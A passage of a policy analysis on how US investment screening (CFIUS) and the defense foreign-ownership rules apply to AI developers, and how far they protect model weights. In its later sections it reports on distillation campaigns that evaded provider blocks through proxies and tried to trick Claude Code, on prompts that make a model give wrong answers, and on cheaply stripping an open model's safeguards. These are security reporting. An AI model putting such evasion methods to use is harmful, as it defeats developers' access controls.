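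The agreement's main weakness is that the government apparently cannot enforce it directly. If G42 let a Chinese company train a model on Microsoft's chips under a false name, Microsoft would have to bring the case. But Microsoft owns part of G42, Microsoft's president sits on G42's board, and a G42 subsidiary builds Microsoft's data centers. Oracle has a similar conflict of interest at TikTok's American joint venture.

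How much this matters depends on the breach. If someone stole model weights, Microsoft would have almost as much reason to act as the government, because it would have lost technology that it sells or that its partners had entrusted to it. It has less reason to investigate a customer who pays on time. It could also settle a breach privately, and Congress and the developers of the other models on its servers might not hear about it.

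## How CFIUS review relates to the foreign-ownership rules for cleared contractors

The US government has more leverage over companies that do its classified work than over Microsoft and G42, because those companies need a facility clearance, which officials can withdraw. A facility clearance is the government's determination that a company may have access to classified information. Before granting one, officials check the company for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, does this for most contractors. An AI developer with a clearance may have to satisfy both DCSA and CFIUS, which can reach different conclusions about the same shareholder.

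### What counts as FOCI

Under the industrial security rule, section 117.11 of title 32 in the eCFR, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide issues affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), a manual for the officials who apply these rules, adds that the power counts even if the foreign interest has never used it. The CFIUS definition of control also covers unused power, but it has no link to classified information. A foreign owner can fully control an American company without raising a FOCI problem, as long as the company neither has nor wants a clearance.

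DCSA assesses a company for FOCI when it seeks a clearance, and again when its circumstances change significantly, whether or not there has been a transaction. Suppose our fund bought its 2 percent stake with a board observer in 2024, CFIUS cleared the purchase, and the developer applied for a facility clearance in 2027. CFIUS normally could not reopen the case, but DCSA would be considering the fund for the first time. DCSA could also demand new protections later if the developer borrowed money abroad or the foreign intelligence threat grew, even if nobody bought more shares.

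### The disclosure form

The company discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). The law firm Debevoise (2025) notes that the May 2025 edition demands much more detail than earlier ones. GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), the form's download page, lists a newer revision from February 2026. In the 2025 edition, the company must state whether any of the following is true:

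- Foreign persons own 5 percent or more of any class of its shares.
- It owns 10 percent or more of a foreign business.
- Foreign persons sit on its board or hold management positions.
- A foreign person has the power to control appointments or decisions.
- It has contracts, side letters or other arrangements with foreign persons.
- It has debts or other obligations to foreign persons.
- In the last fiscal year, it earned at least 5 percent of its revenue or net income from one foreign person, or at least 15 percent of its revenue or net income from foreign persons in total.
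- Its managers also hold positions with foreign persons, or advise or represent them.
- Anything else suggests that a foreign person could influence it in a way that exposes government information or harms government contracts.

Answering yes to a question on the form does not disqualify the company, but it must supply documents to explain the answer. The official estimate of 100 minutes per response seems too low for a developer that has investors in a dozen countries and must attach its shareholder agreements and a full list of owners. Lying on the form is a crime, and the company can lose its clearance for it.

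The 5 percent threshold applies to each class of shares. Startups often create a new class of preferred shares for each funding round, so a fund with 2 percent of the whole company may own far more than 5 percent of one class. The company must also identify foreign investors from the same country who together hold 5 percent or more.

The form is better than the CFIUS test for covered investments at identifying foreign leverage over a developer. CFIUS cannot review an ordinary foreign loan or a contract to rent servers from a foreign state's data-center company, but a cleared developer must disclose both. Almost any developer with customers abroad must answer yes to the question about contracts. A developer with many such contracts can summarize most of them by country if they are unrelated to defense and bring in less than 5 percent of its gross income. It must still name every foreign supplier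 whose software or services it uses in government work.

### How DCSA weighs the answers

DCSA considers the company, the foreign interest and the foreign government together. It looks at any record of spying on American targets or of illegal technology transfers, how well the company has complied with US law, and how sensitive the classified information is. It also considers the size and nature of the foreign stake, whether a foreign government is behind it, and what security agreements that government has with the United States. The agency requests counterintelligence assessments of every business in the ownership chain.

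Much of this resembles the threat part of a CFIUS case, but here the burden is on the company. A company under FOCI cannot get a clearance until it has protections that satisfy DCSA, whereas a foreign investment can go ahead unless the government finds a reason to stop it. DCSA may refuse a clearance solely because the company cannot identify who owns 5 percent or more of it, for example when a foreign hedge fund will not reveal its investors.

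When a foreign interest has influence over a company but doesn't own it, DCSA can ask the company to change or end a loan, find other sources of income, or show that it could survive without the foreign interest. An AI developer that relied on a foreign state for computing power might have to find another supplier. The draft CFIUS agreement for our fund had no similar remedy for the developer's dependence on the fund's money.

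### Five ways to deal with foreign ownership

DCSA has five standard instruments for addressing foreign ownership. Each takes more power from the foreign owner than the one before, except that the fifth is nearly identical to the fourth. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives examples of the mildest ones.

**A board resolution** is for a foreign shareholder that cannot appoint a director, such as a British citizen with 10 percent of the votes and no right to a board seat. The directors name the shareholder, state what it owns, and certify that it does not need classified information and that the company can keep it from getting any. They confirm each year that the resolution still works. The board's membership does not change, and the company may share unclassified information with the shareholder, within the export rules.

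**A security control agreement** is used when a foreign shareholder can choose a director but does not effectively own or control the company. The shareholder keeps its representative on the board, called an inside director, who may take part in ordinary business decisions but may not see classified information. The board must also include at least one outside director, who must be an American citizen living in the United States, with a security clearance and no previous involvement with the company or the foreign shareholder. The agreement does not limit the classified work the company may do.

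In DCSA's example, a Danish corporation holds 25 percent of a company's votes and has a right to board representation. Under Baker McKenzie's rule of thumb, CFIUS could treat the acquisition of that stake as a control transaction while DCSA treated the company as under American control.

**A special security agreement** lets a foreign interest that owns or controls the company take part directly in running it. DCSA describes a board with three outside directors, one or two cleared American officers, and one or two inside directors who represent the owner. The owner may receive information about the business, but not about classified or export-controlled matters. Before the company can access the most sensitive categories of information, including top secret information and nuclear weapons data, the government may have to determine that access is in the national interest. The agencies responsible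 for some of these categories must agree.

**A proxy agreement** goes further, because the foreign owner gives up its votes. Three cleared Americans with no previous ties to the company or owner cast those votes and sit on the board, and the owner has no director of its own. The owner mainly keeps the right to approve a few major steps, such as a merger, the sale of a substantial part of the assets, or a bankruptcy filing. It may talk to the proxy holders within limits set by the agreement, but none of its visits to the company count as routine. In return, the company can compete for any classified work without a national interest determination.

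This last benefit matters most for a government-owned investor. The Defense Department generally needs a waiver to award a contract involving the most sensitive categories of information to a company that a foreign government effectively controls, but not if the company is under a proxy agreement.

**A voting trust** has almost the same effect, except that the foreign owner also transfers legal title to its shares to the trustees. The law firm's guide Steptoe's *Navigating Joint CFIUS and DSS Jurisdiction* reported in 2015 that companies rarely used these trusts. (DSS was DCSA's earlier name.)

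Under all of these except the board resolution, the company must form a permanent security committee of its board, made up of the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and the directors who are cleared officers. It needs a plan to keep foreign employees and visitors away from restricted information and, in most cases, another to separate its email and networks from the owner's. It generally cannot share an address with a foreign parent. The committee's chair must report all violations annually, including accidental ones. DCSA meets the committee at least once a year. A meeting reveals less than an inspection of the servers, but most companies with CFIUS agreements had no site visit in 2025.

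### The two processes compared

| | CFIUS review | FOCI assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 721 of the Defense Production Act | Executive Order 12829 and the industrial security rule |
| Trigger | A foreign investment | Seeking or holding a facility clearance |
| Clock | Fixed by statute: 30 days for a declaration, 45 plus 45 for a notice | No overall limit; normally 30 days for the company's plan and 30 for DCSA's response |
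| Standard | Whether the deal creates a national security risk that other laws do not adequately address | Whether a foreign interest's power could expose classified information or harm classified work |
| Information protected | Any kind, if its exposure through the deal threatens national security | Classified information and, under many FOCI agreements, export-controlled information |
| Continuing duty | None after an unconditional clearance; reports and audits under many mitigation agreements | Reports of significant changes; yearly reports or certifications under FOCI instruments |
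| Sanction | Fines, new conditions or a forced sale | Suspension or loss of the clearance |

DCSA cannot order a foreign owner to sell its shares. If the owner refuses every mitigation instrument, the company usually loses its classified work but continues its other business. In exceptional cases, the company can get a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract that a government agency considers essential.

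Steptoe warns that a buyer who closes a small classified business to avoid the foreign-ownership rules can put the company in breach of its contracts and lead the government to exclude it from future ones. An angry government customer can also make CFIUS more worried about the purchase.

### A deal that meets both

Suppose our developer has a clearance and the fund agrees to buy 26 percent and appoint a director. If the purchase counts as an acquisition, the developer must notify DCSA when negotiations begin. It must also identify the fund and propose a way to deal with the FOCI. The parties might not file with CFIUS until months later, so DCSA may start its review first.

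Once the CFIUS review of a notice begins, the Defense Department follows its own timetable. By day 10, DCSA tells the department's CFIUS staff whether the developer has a clearance and at what level. It then sends a memorandum on the developer's classified contracts, any known security problems and the progress of its talks with the parties. Under *DoD Procedures for Reviewing and Monitoring Transactions* (2021), the parts of the department with an interest in the deal submit their assessments by day 21. By day 45, the department must tell the committee whether it wants an investigation. Beyond its role in classified work, DCSA supplies counterintelligence assessments and can recommend terms for a CFIUS agreement.

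Before the department proposes such terms, it must check whether another law already addresses the risk adequately. A FOCI agreement can cover the classified contracts, which would leave CFIUS to address the commercial model weights and users' data. The two may still overlap if, for instance, CFIUS tries to move sensitive unclassified products into a subsidiary that has a clearance and DCSA-approved directors. In 2021 the space company Momentus agreed to appoint a CFIUS-approved director (Kyle 2022, *When CFIUS Mitigation Agreements and FOCI Reviews Overlap*).

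The CFIUS deadline can arrive before a FOCI agreement is ready, because negotiating one typically took several months, according to Steptoe's 2015 account. DCSA can then recommend a full CFIUS investigation or ask for more time, and the parties can withdraw and refile. If DCSA requests a FOCI plan, a company that does not submit it within 30 days risks losing its clearance or having its application stopped.

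If the deal closes without acceptable protections, DCSA invalidates the clearance. The developer then can't receive new classified material or bid for new classified contracts, but it may be able to continue existing work if the customer needs it and the information is safe. To avoid this, parties could often sign a letter committing to the main FOCI terms and interim protections, then close while they negotiated the details.

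CFIUS and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) act under separate laws, so neither agency's decision binds the other. Even after CFIUS clears a deal and its safe harbor applies, DCSA can reject the company's plan for mitigating foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI), or demand a stricter one two years later. And if DCSA accepts a plan for the classified contracts, CFIUS can still object because of what the investor might learn about the company's commercial models.

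Holland & Knight's podcast *Analyzing the Overlap Between CFIUS and FOCI* (2025) notes that, in practice, CFIUS and DCSA each have reason to listen to the other. Steptoe adds that complaints from DCSA can strengthen the position of the CFIUS members most opposed to a deal. DCSA must also tell CFIUS about any deal it learns of that the parties have not filed. A side letter that never appears in a commercial database may therefore reach CFIUS through a cleared company's Form 328.

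### The four stakes again

The table applies when the developer is a TID US business only because it holds its users' health data, and the fund belongs to a government outside the four excepted countries. The FOCI results for a cleared developer are estimates, since DCSA decides case by case.

| What the fund buys | CFIUS, with or without a clearance | FOCI, no classified work | FOCI, cleared developer |
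|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 2 percent, no other rights | Outside review | No assessment | Probably nothing, or a board resolution |
| (b) 2 percent and an observer | Filing voluntary | No assessment | Probably a board resolution that keeps the observer out of classified discussions |
| (c) 2 percent and technical briefings | Outside review | No assessment | Disclosure, perhaps with limits on the briefings |
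| (d) 26 percent and a director | Filing mandatory | No assessment | Security control agreement, or a special security agreement if the fund has effective control |

A board observer is hard to classify because the industrial security rule refers to representation on the board and does not mention observers. A 2023 presentation on the website of NDIA, a defense industry association, includes a "special board resolution" for minority owners without control when the remaining risks concern operations and influence. The resolution seems to fit an observer better than a security control agreement does, but DCSA could insist on the agreement, which is stricter.

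The briefings are where FOCI rules cover something CFIUS does not. A cleared developer must disclose the agreement to give them, even though the purchase is outside CFIUS review. DCSA might take no action on the briefings if they contain nothing classified or export-controlled.

DCSA would have more reason to intervene if the fund received the weights of a model that the military also used on classified networks. The fund's government could study its copy for weaknesses, such as prompts that make the model give wrong answers, and DCSA could argue that this would harm the classified contract.

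### When the rules cover weights

DCSA's main concern is classified information, and the weights of a commercial model normally are not classified. Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify information only if it owns, controls or produces the information, or if someone else produces it for the government. It generally can't classify a model that a company trained with private money for private customers.

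Classified training data could change that. The industrial security rule requires employees who incorporate or restate classified information in new material to mark that material as classified. The rule doesn't mention model weights, but a model trained on classified documents may be able to reproduce passages from them, so there is a strong case for treating its weights as classified. The developer would then have to keep the weights from anyone, including its own engineers, who lacks the right clearance or a need to see them. The commercial model it started from would remain unclassified.

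The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also requires many companies under foreign ownership, control or influence to protect unclassified export-controlled information. When the Commerce Control List had an entry for model weights, a cleared developer with a foreign-appointed director might have had to cover its largest closed models in its plan for protecting that information. Now that the entry is gone, an ordinary commercial model is unlikely to need this protection.

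Companies can further limit what the rules cover by how they organize classified work. Steptoe describes a common strategy in which a foreign buyer puts all of a company's classified work into a cleared subsidiary, so that the FOCI agreement binds only that subsidiary. An AI developer could do the same and give the subsidiary a copy of its commercial weights to adapt for the government. The subsidiary would have outside directors, separate networks and yearly meetings with DCSA, but the parent would keep the original weights, and the foreign fund's observer would attend the parent's board meetings.

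A government customer could close part of this gap through its contract, for instance by requiring the parent to limit who can copy the version it supplies. That requirement would not depend on whether the developer had foreign shareholders.

### Extending the checks to unclassified contracts

In 2019, Congress extended FOCI requirements to some unclassified defense work. Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 requires certain contractors and subcontractors to disclose their beneficial owners and any FOCI to DCSA, keep that information current and accept measures to reduce the risk (Clifford Chance, 2026). Section 819 of the fiscal year 2021 act required the Defense Department to write these duties into its contracting rules and to examine the contractors periodically.

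Seven years later, the process was still unfinished. The Department of Defense's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2024) set out procedures for the department's own officials, but putting the duties into contracts required a rule, which the department proposed on May 7, 2026. Comments were due by July 6, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), and the firm expected a final rule later in the year. As of July 2026, the rule was still a proposal.

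The Defense Department's proposal to extend foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) requirements to uncleared contractors would apply to contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026) warns that the proposal could delay government purchases and disrupt corporate deals. In its comments on the proposal, CODSIA (2026), a council of industry associations, supported the department's aim of protecting sensitive data and systems. The law firm Venable (2026) points out that the draft omits section 847's requirement that officials consider FOCI when they decide whether a company is responsible enough to receive a contract.

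Under the 2024 procedures, DCSA has 25 working days to review a contractor that the department is considering for an award. The contractor must agree to any protections before the award and should have them in place within 90 days after it. If no protection would work, the department may not award the contract.

The 25-day deadline will be hard to meet if the new rule covers as many companies as the department expects. The law-firm alert *DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026) says the rule could affect up to 37,740 contractors and subcontractors, which Pillsbury describes as a nearly twentyfold expansion. Bloomberg Law's *DOD Tightens Oversight on Foreign Investments, Helps Contractors* (2025) says DCSA's checks used to be limited mainly to the roughly 1,200 companies a year that qualified during the clearance process. At that pace, reviewing 37,740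 companies would take more than 31 years. Many presumably have no significant foreign ties, so most reviews should be much quicker than a full FOCI case.

For AI developers, the most important part of the proposal is the exception for commercial products and services. The department could spend $50 million on subscriptions to a developer's standard model without the developer having to make the disclosure, unless an official determined that the contract put national security or sensitive data, systems or processes at risk. A model built specifically for military planning would be less likely to count as commercial. The developer might then have to disclose our fund's 2 percent stake and its observer, and accept limits on what the observer could learn.

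Under the 2024 procedures, however, those limits end once the developer has no covered defense contracts left, even if it still uses the same weights.

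## What investment screening can and cannot secure for model weights

A foreign intelligence service that wants an AI developer's weights has many ways to go after them, and buying shares is only one. Screening investors protects the weights to the extent that five claims are true:

- A stake can give the investor a path to the weights.
- The government finds out about the stake.
- Conditions on the deal, or a refusal, can close the path.
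- Officials can check that the parties keep to the conditions.
- An investor that CFIUS turns away has no equally good path left.

### What a stake adds to an attack

There is no public case of an investor obtaining an AI developer's weights through its shareholding. The realistic danger is that an investor's board observer, rather than taking the weights, tells someone more skilled at stealing them which cloud account holds them, which dozen employees can copy them, or which security project the board postponed to save money.

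An observer's access to such information is a much greater concern at a startup of twenty people, where the observer may know every engineer by name, than at a company with thousands of employees. Directors of the larger company rarely hear such details, since the board may see a page or two on security each quarter, and a spy could learn much of the same information from job advertisements and employees' public profiles.

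The closest documented parallel is the Chinese group Fosun's 2015 purchase of Wright USA, which insured staff of the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. According to Swift and Soh, the purchase gave Fosun access to the names, job titles and personal details of tens of thousands of intelligence officials, some of them undercover, without any hacking. Fosun bought the whole company, so the case is weak evidence of what an investor with a 2 percent stake and a board observer could learn, and access does not prove that Fosun passed anything to Beijing. But the much shorter list of people who can copy a model's weights is the same kind of information.

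### Whether the government finds out

CFIUS looked at the Wright purchase only after Fosun had the records. Swift and Soh blame the late review on secrecy about who owns companies. More than two million corporations and limited liability companies are formed in the United States every year. The Corporate Transparency Act was meant to make companies disclose their owners, but the Treasury's rule under the Act exempts more than 99 percent of the companies Congress intended to cover.

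An American shell company under foreign control is still a foreign person, so CFIUS has jurisdiction if the deal is otherwise covered. The claim that an adversary can use such a shell to bypass CFIUS entirely therefore goes too far, but the committee may not know that the deal falls under its jurisdiction.

An investor that conceals its ownership and takes no special rights in an AI developer learns almost nothing from its shares. To get technical secrets, it needs a board seat or a side letter, and then the developer's lawyers at least know whom they are dealing with and can ask where the money comes from. A startup about to run out of cash has less reason to ask. CFIUS can also question the parties to an unfiled deal, but only after it has a lead. Dechert notes that since late 2024 the committee has been able to request whatever it needs to determine whether it has jurisdiction.

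CFIUS can't review a stake that falls outside its legal authority, even if it knows about the investment. The public knew about most of the large Gulf investments in AI developers within days, but CFIUS could have reviewed them only if they gave the investor control or the right kind of access, board rights, or decision rights.

### Closing the path and keeping it closed

If CFIUS reviews our fund's purchase and clears it under the draft agreement, a skeptic would say that the agreement protects the model weights from the fund but doesn't change anyone else's chances of obtaining them.

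The access list and download logs that a national security agreement requires help protect model weights against any thief, so a developer with a foreign investor may end up better protected than a rival with only American ones. But that protection depends on who happens to invest. A developer that found the security terms expensive could get rid of them by persuading the investor to give up its board observer and its access to technical information, even though the weights would be just as valuable.

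Monitors can check compliance with only some terms of a national security agreement. An access list is far easier to inspect than TikTok's code was, but nobody can monitor what a board observer says in private. If keeping information from the observer looks inadequate, CFIUS can require the investor to sell its stake, as it reportedly did at Rain AI.

So the first four claims hold up reasonably well in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the investor has real access and the developer is trustworthy and falls under the rules. The claim about other paths is much weaker.

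### Other ways for the weights to leave

Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said the Chinese Communist Party seems to view hacking as "one tool among many for acquiring U.S. technology". The Party also buys data from vendors, gathers more through Chinese firms' position in markets such as commercial drones, and intercepts data in transit. A government that loses a board seat because of investment screening can still try these other methods.

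Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligence service has a 30 percent chance of stealing a developer's weights this year without help from any investor, and that an observer's information would raise the chance to 35 percent. Removing the observer eliminates the extra 5 percentage points but leaves the 30 percent risk unchanged.

Those 5 points may still be worth having, because forcing a government to use riskier methods has some value, even if the government has many of them. An intruder can set off an alarm and a recruited employee can go to prison, but an observer can attend meetings for years without breaking any law, at almost no risk to the intelligence service.

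| Route | Does CFIUS review reach it? | What else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Information and board rights | Yes, if the developer and the rights both qualify | The developer's own refusal |
| Pressure on management | Barely; an agreement can limit further investment | Other sources of money and computing power |
| Staff recruited by a foreign service | No, apart from the investor's own people | Vetting, access limits, logs |
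| Network intrusion | No, except as a side effect of an agreement | Computer security |
| Suppliers | Only if a foreign investor buys into an American supplier, or a foreign supplier into the developer | Purchasing rules and contracts |
| Hosting abroad | No, unless an agreement about a stake restricts it | Export controls, contracts with the host |
| Voluntary release | No, unless an agreement forbids it | The developer's own policy, or new legislation |
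| Distillation | No | Customer checks and detection of suspicious use |

### Intruders, employees and suppliers

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, ranging from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribed employees and tampered equipment. None of these examples requires the attacker to own a stake in the developer.

Intrusion has probably become easier since then. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a think tank's set of proposals for frontier AI, expects AI to give attackers an advantage by speeding up the search for vulnerabilities. It expects defenders to adapt more slowly unless the government keeps supporting them. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP cited an American developer's tests of the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In those tests, the model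 could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download the Zhipu model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. As intrusion gets easier, a foreign government loses less when CFIUS refuses it a board seat.

CFIUS can keep an investor's employees away from the developer's systems, but it has no say over whom the developer hires. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Barring them would severely damage the industry and send many of them to its competitors, and it would not stop a foreign intelligence service from bribing an American employee.

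The article recommends that developers vet people according to the harm they could do. Most employees would need only a check against government lists. Those who test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities would face questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who can move raw weights would face the most rigorous checks, repeated over time. The SL5 Task Force, a group writing a security standard meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, proposes similar tiers.

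California law makes it harder to vet job candidates for foreign influence, and most of the large developers are based there. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and let the candidate request the report. One counterespionage specialist told the Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because they don't want to give a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting as one possibility. The government could then keep the sensitive findings and give the developer only a recommendation. Neither the disclosure rule nor this kind of help depends on who the developer's shareholders are.

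Investment screening only partly covers the risk from suppliers. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that attackers can use cooling systems and building-management software as well as servers, and advises companies to find out who makes, updates and ultimately owns the equipment. In October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and spoiled the food. A hijacked cooling system is more likely to shut a data center down than to leak a model, but an intruder could use it to try to reach the servers if they share a network. CFIUS can review a Chinese company's purchase of the American firm that writes the cooling software, but not an AI developer's decision to buy the same software from a Chinese firm.

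### Weights that leave with the developer's consent

Model weights can leave the country without being stolen if the developer itself sends them abroad. Copies of American models are probably already running in the UAE under cloud contracts that CFIUS cannot review. A national security agreement over a foreign investor's stake can require the developer to ask permission before opening a new site, but a developer with no such agreement can sign the same contract without asking.

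A developer can also publish its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-20b. CFIUS then has no secret left to protect, and a foreign laboratory can study or retrain the model. The committee could conceivably forbid publication in a mitigation agreement if a foreign investor had a say in the decision, since the investor might push to publish. But it couldn't forbid publication simply because that would help China.

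Foreign laboratories can also buy the data used to train models. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that American firms build training data and sell it to Chinese laboratories, which use it for their own models. The two House committees reached a similar finding. The buyers do not get model weights, but they do get some of the expert work that made American models good. Dagher argues that officials could stop the sales under existing law. CFIUS law could not be used for this, because a data sale involves no investment.

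### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A company sends many prompts to, say, Claude, saves the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. Companies commonly do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model breaks the terms under which American developers sell access.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation on a huge scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to the agencies, the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and less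 expensive.

The companies reached the models through ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. They got around bans on Chinese users through a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. When a provider blocked one path, software automatically switched to another. MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

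Some details of the advisory conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the American models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions, or the dates may be wrong. This is a reason to be careful with the account of any single model, but the broader accusation covers five other companies and does not depend on it.

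None of the six needed shares in an American developer, since a subscription was enough. The defenses that the agencies recommend don't involve ownership either. The agencies want developers to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum capacity, share information about suspicious users, and subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation. A developer that suspects the wrong customer will then give a paying customer slightly worse answers.

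Still, distillation is a poor substitute for the weights in some respects. The copier needs its own base model and many chips, and can learn only from the outputs users can see. A thief with the weights has the whole model, including abilities the developer trained it to withhold. An outsider also cannot distill an unreleased model unless someone inside the developer provides access. Board rights and technical briefings therefore matter most for unreleased models. For a model already on sale, a foreign government can get much of the commercial value through distillation even if CFIUS denies it board rights.

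### Leverage without rights

An investor may also influence a developer without any of the rights that CFIUS looks for. The best evidence that developers worry about this is still the message Dario Amodei sent to Anthropic's staff in July 2025 about taking money from the Gulf. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his reason for wanting the money, which was that he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it.

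*Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Amodei wanted the investments to be purely financial but expected that hoping for later rounds would make other demands harder to refuse. He also feared that the largest sums might not be available unless Anthropic agreed to some of those demands. By early September, Anthropic had named Qatar's sovereign fund as a "significant" investor, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025).

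Passive money arguably buys very little influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out that the company's founders can outvote everyone else on general matters. A fund's threat to stay out of the next round matters only if nobody else will take its place, and plenty of others wanted to. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in the September 2025 round and at $965 billion in its last private round. Since its listing, the company can also sell new shares to the public. A Gulf fund's leverage over Anthropic was almost certainly greater when Amodei wrote the message than it is now.

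Anthropic still needs money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic may well cover the difference from revenue, but if growth slows, a government with $100 billion to invest could pay for an eighth of those commitments. Smaller, unlisted developers have fewer alternatives to such an investor.

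A dispute in early 2026 provides some evidence of how investors behave when they have an interest in a developer's decisions. The US government moved to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company and the Pentagon disagreed over military uses of its models. Fortune (2026) spoke to six investors and found them divided. One was disappointed that the argument had become public, though he respected the company's position. Anthropic then sued the Pentagon, so worried shareholders evidently could not make it back down. But these investors had different interests, and several funds that answer to one government would more easily agree on what they want.

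Investors can also seek influence outside the company. During the dispute over the June 2026 export order, reports emerged that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the White House. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. The effect of the contact is unclear. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, and its influence comes at least as much from its supply contracts and its standing in Washington as from its non-voting shares. As an American company, it is not subject to CFIUS review.

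This sort of influence would most plausibly reach the weights through the choice of where to host them. For example, a developer's executives might hope that a Gulf fund will put $5 billion into the next round, while the fund's government wants American models to run in its new data center. The developer could sign an ordinary hosting agreement and move the weights there without any contract linking the hosting to the investment, and CFIUS would have no transaction to review. No public evidence shows that a Gulf fund has made such a bargain, but if one did, outsiders would see only two separate business decisions that each made sense.

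### Wider powers and lighter review for CFIUS

Like Trump, Swift and Soh want CFIUS to review some greenfield investments in new American businesses. CFIUS generally cannot review these now unless the site is near a listed military base or at certain ports. They suggest a limited extension to new businesses that are near sensitive sites, are in sectors where filing is already mandatory, or have investors with links to adversaries or to countries that the Commerce Department classes as non-market economies.

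Data centers are probably the greenfield businesses that matter most for model weights. CFIUS can review a foreign company's purchase of an existing American data center, but it usually can't review a new one that the company builds and rents to an AI developer, even though both would hold the same weights. Swift and Soh's proposal would cover a Chinese builder but would probably miss one from the Gulf, unless the site was sensitive, because ordinary AI data centers aren't in a mandatory-filing sector.

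A new Chinese laboratory in California would employ researchers who remember how their former employers trained their models, though it would hold no American weights. CFIUS could stop the laboratory from opening, but it could not stop the researchers from taking jobs in Shanghai.

Congress could also name the weights of the most capable models as a critical technology for CFIUS purposes, which would close the gap left by the repeal of the export-control entry for weights. A small stake that came with a right to technical briefings on how to train such a model would then be reviewable again. Filing would still be voluntary for most small stakes, because exporting the weights would need no license. The change would leave the rest of the system as it is, but it would address only the first route in the table.

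However, there is also pressure to lighten review for trusted investors. Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in a paper on the committee's efficiency, call CFIUS ripe for reform, seven years after FIRRMA widened its reach. The Known Investor Program is the government's main attempt so far to speed up review. Swift and Soh support its goals but think the fundamental challenge is "corporate opacity" rather than long approval times. The two views can both be right. A fast track doesn't directly protect model weights, but it may give officials more time to look for unfiled side letters at small AI companies.

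### Export controls on weights

*AI Foundation Models and National Security*, a 2025 law journal article, treats investment review and export law as two of the government's main powers over foreign access to American AI. The pairing is right because export controls cover much of what CFIUS misses. A license requirement for weights would apply even to a developer with no foreign shareholders. Commerce could block the transfer of weights to a data center in a risky country, or set conditions on who guards the data center. Giving a copy to a foreign employee in California would count as an export too. The requirement would also make the weights a critical technology for CFIUS again.

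Export controls on models gained a bad reputation in June 2026, when two of the most capable American models became unavailable worldwide for 18 days. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) called for options between those extremes. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that such reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research. Most of the damage came from controlling every foreign user's access at short notice. A rule about copies of the weights would still let customers send prompts, though it would slow developers that want servers near customers abroad.

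Export controls rely on exporters to apply for licenses, so they don't stop theft. They also work badly when companies can't read the rules. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) pointed out that the administration had not published its framework for advanced models, and that it was unclear whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Security duties for every developer

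The remaining option is to require developers to protect their weights whoever owns the company. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. This addresses a recurring weakness of investment screening, which applies only to foreign investment even though a spy who bribes an engineer does the same harm at a company with only American shareholders.

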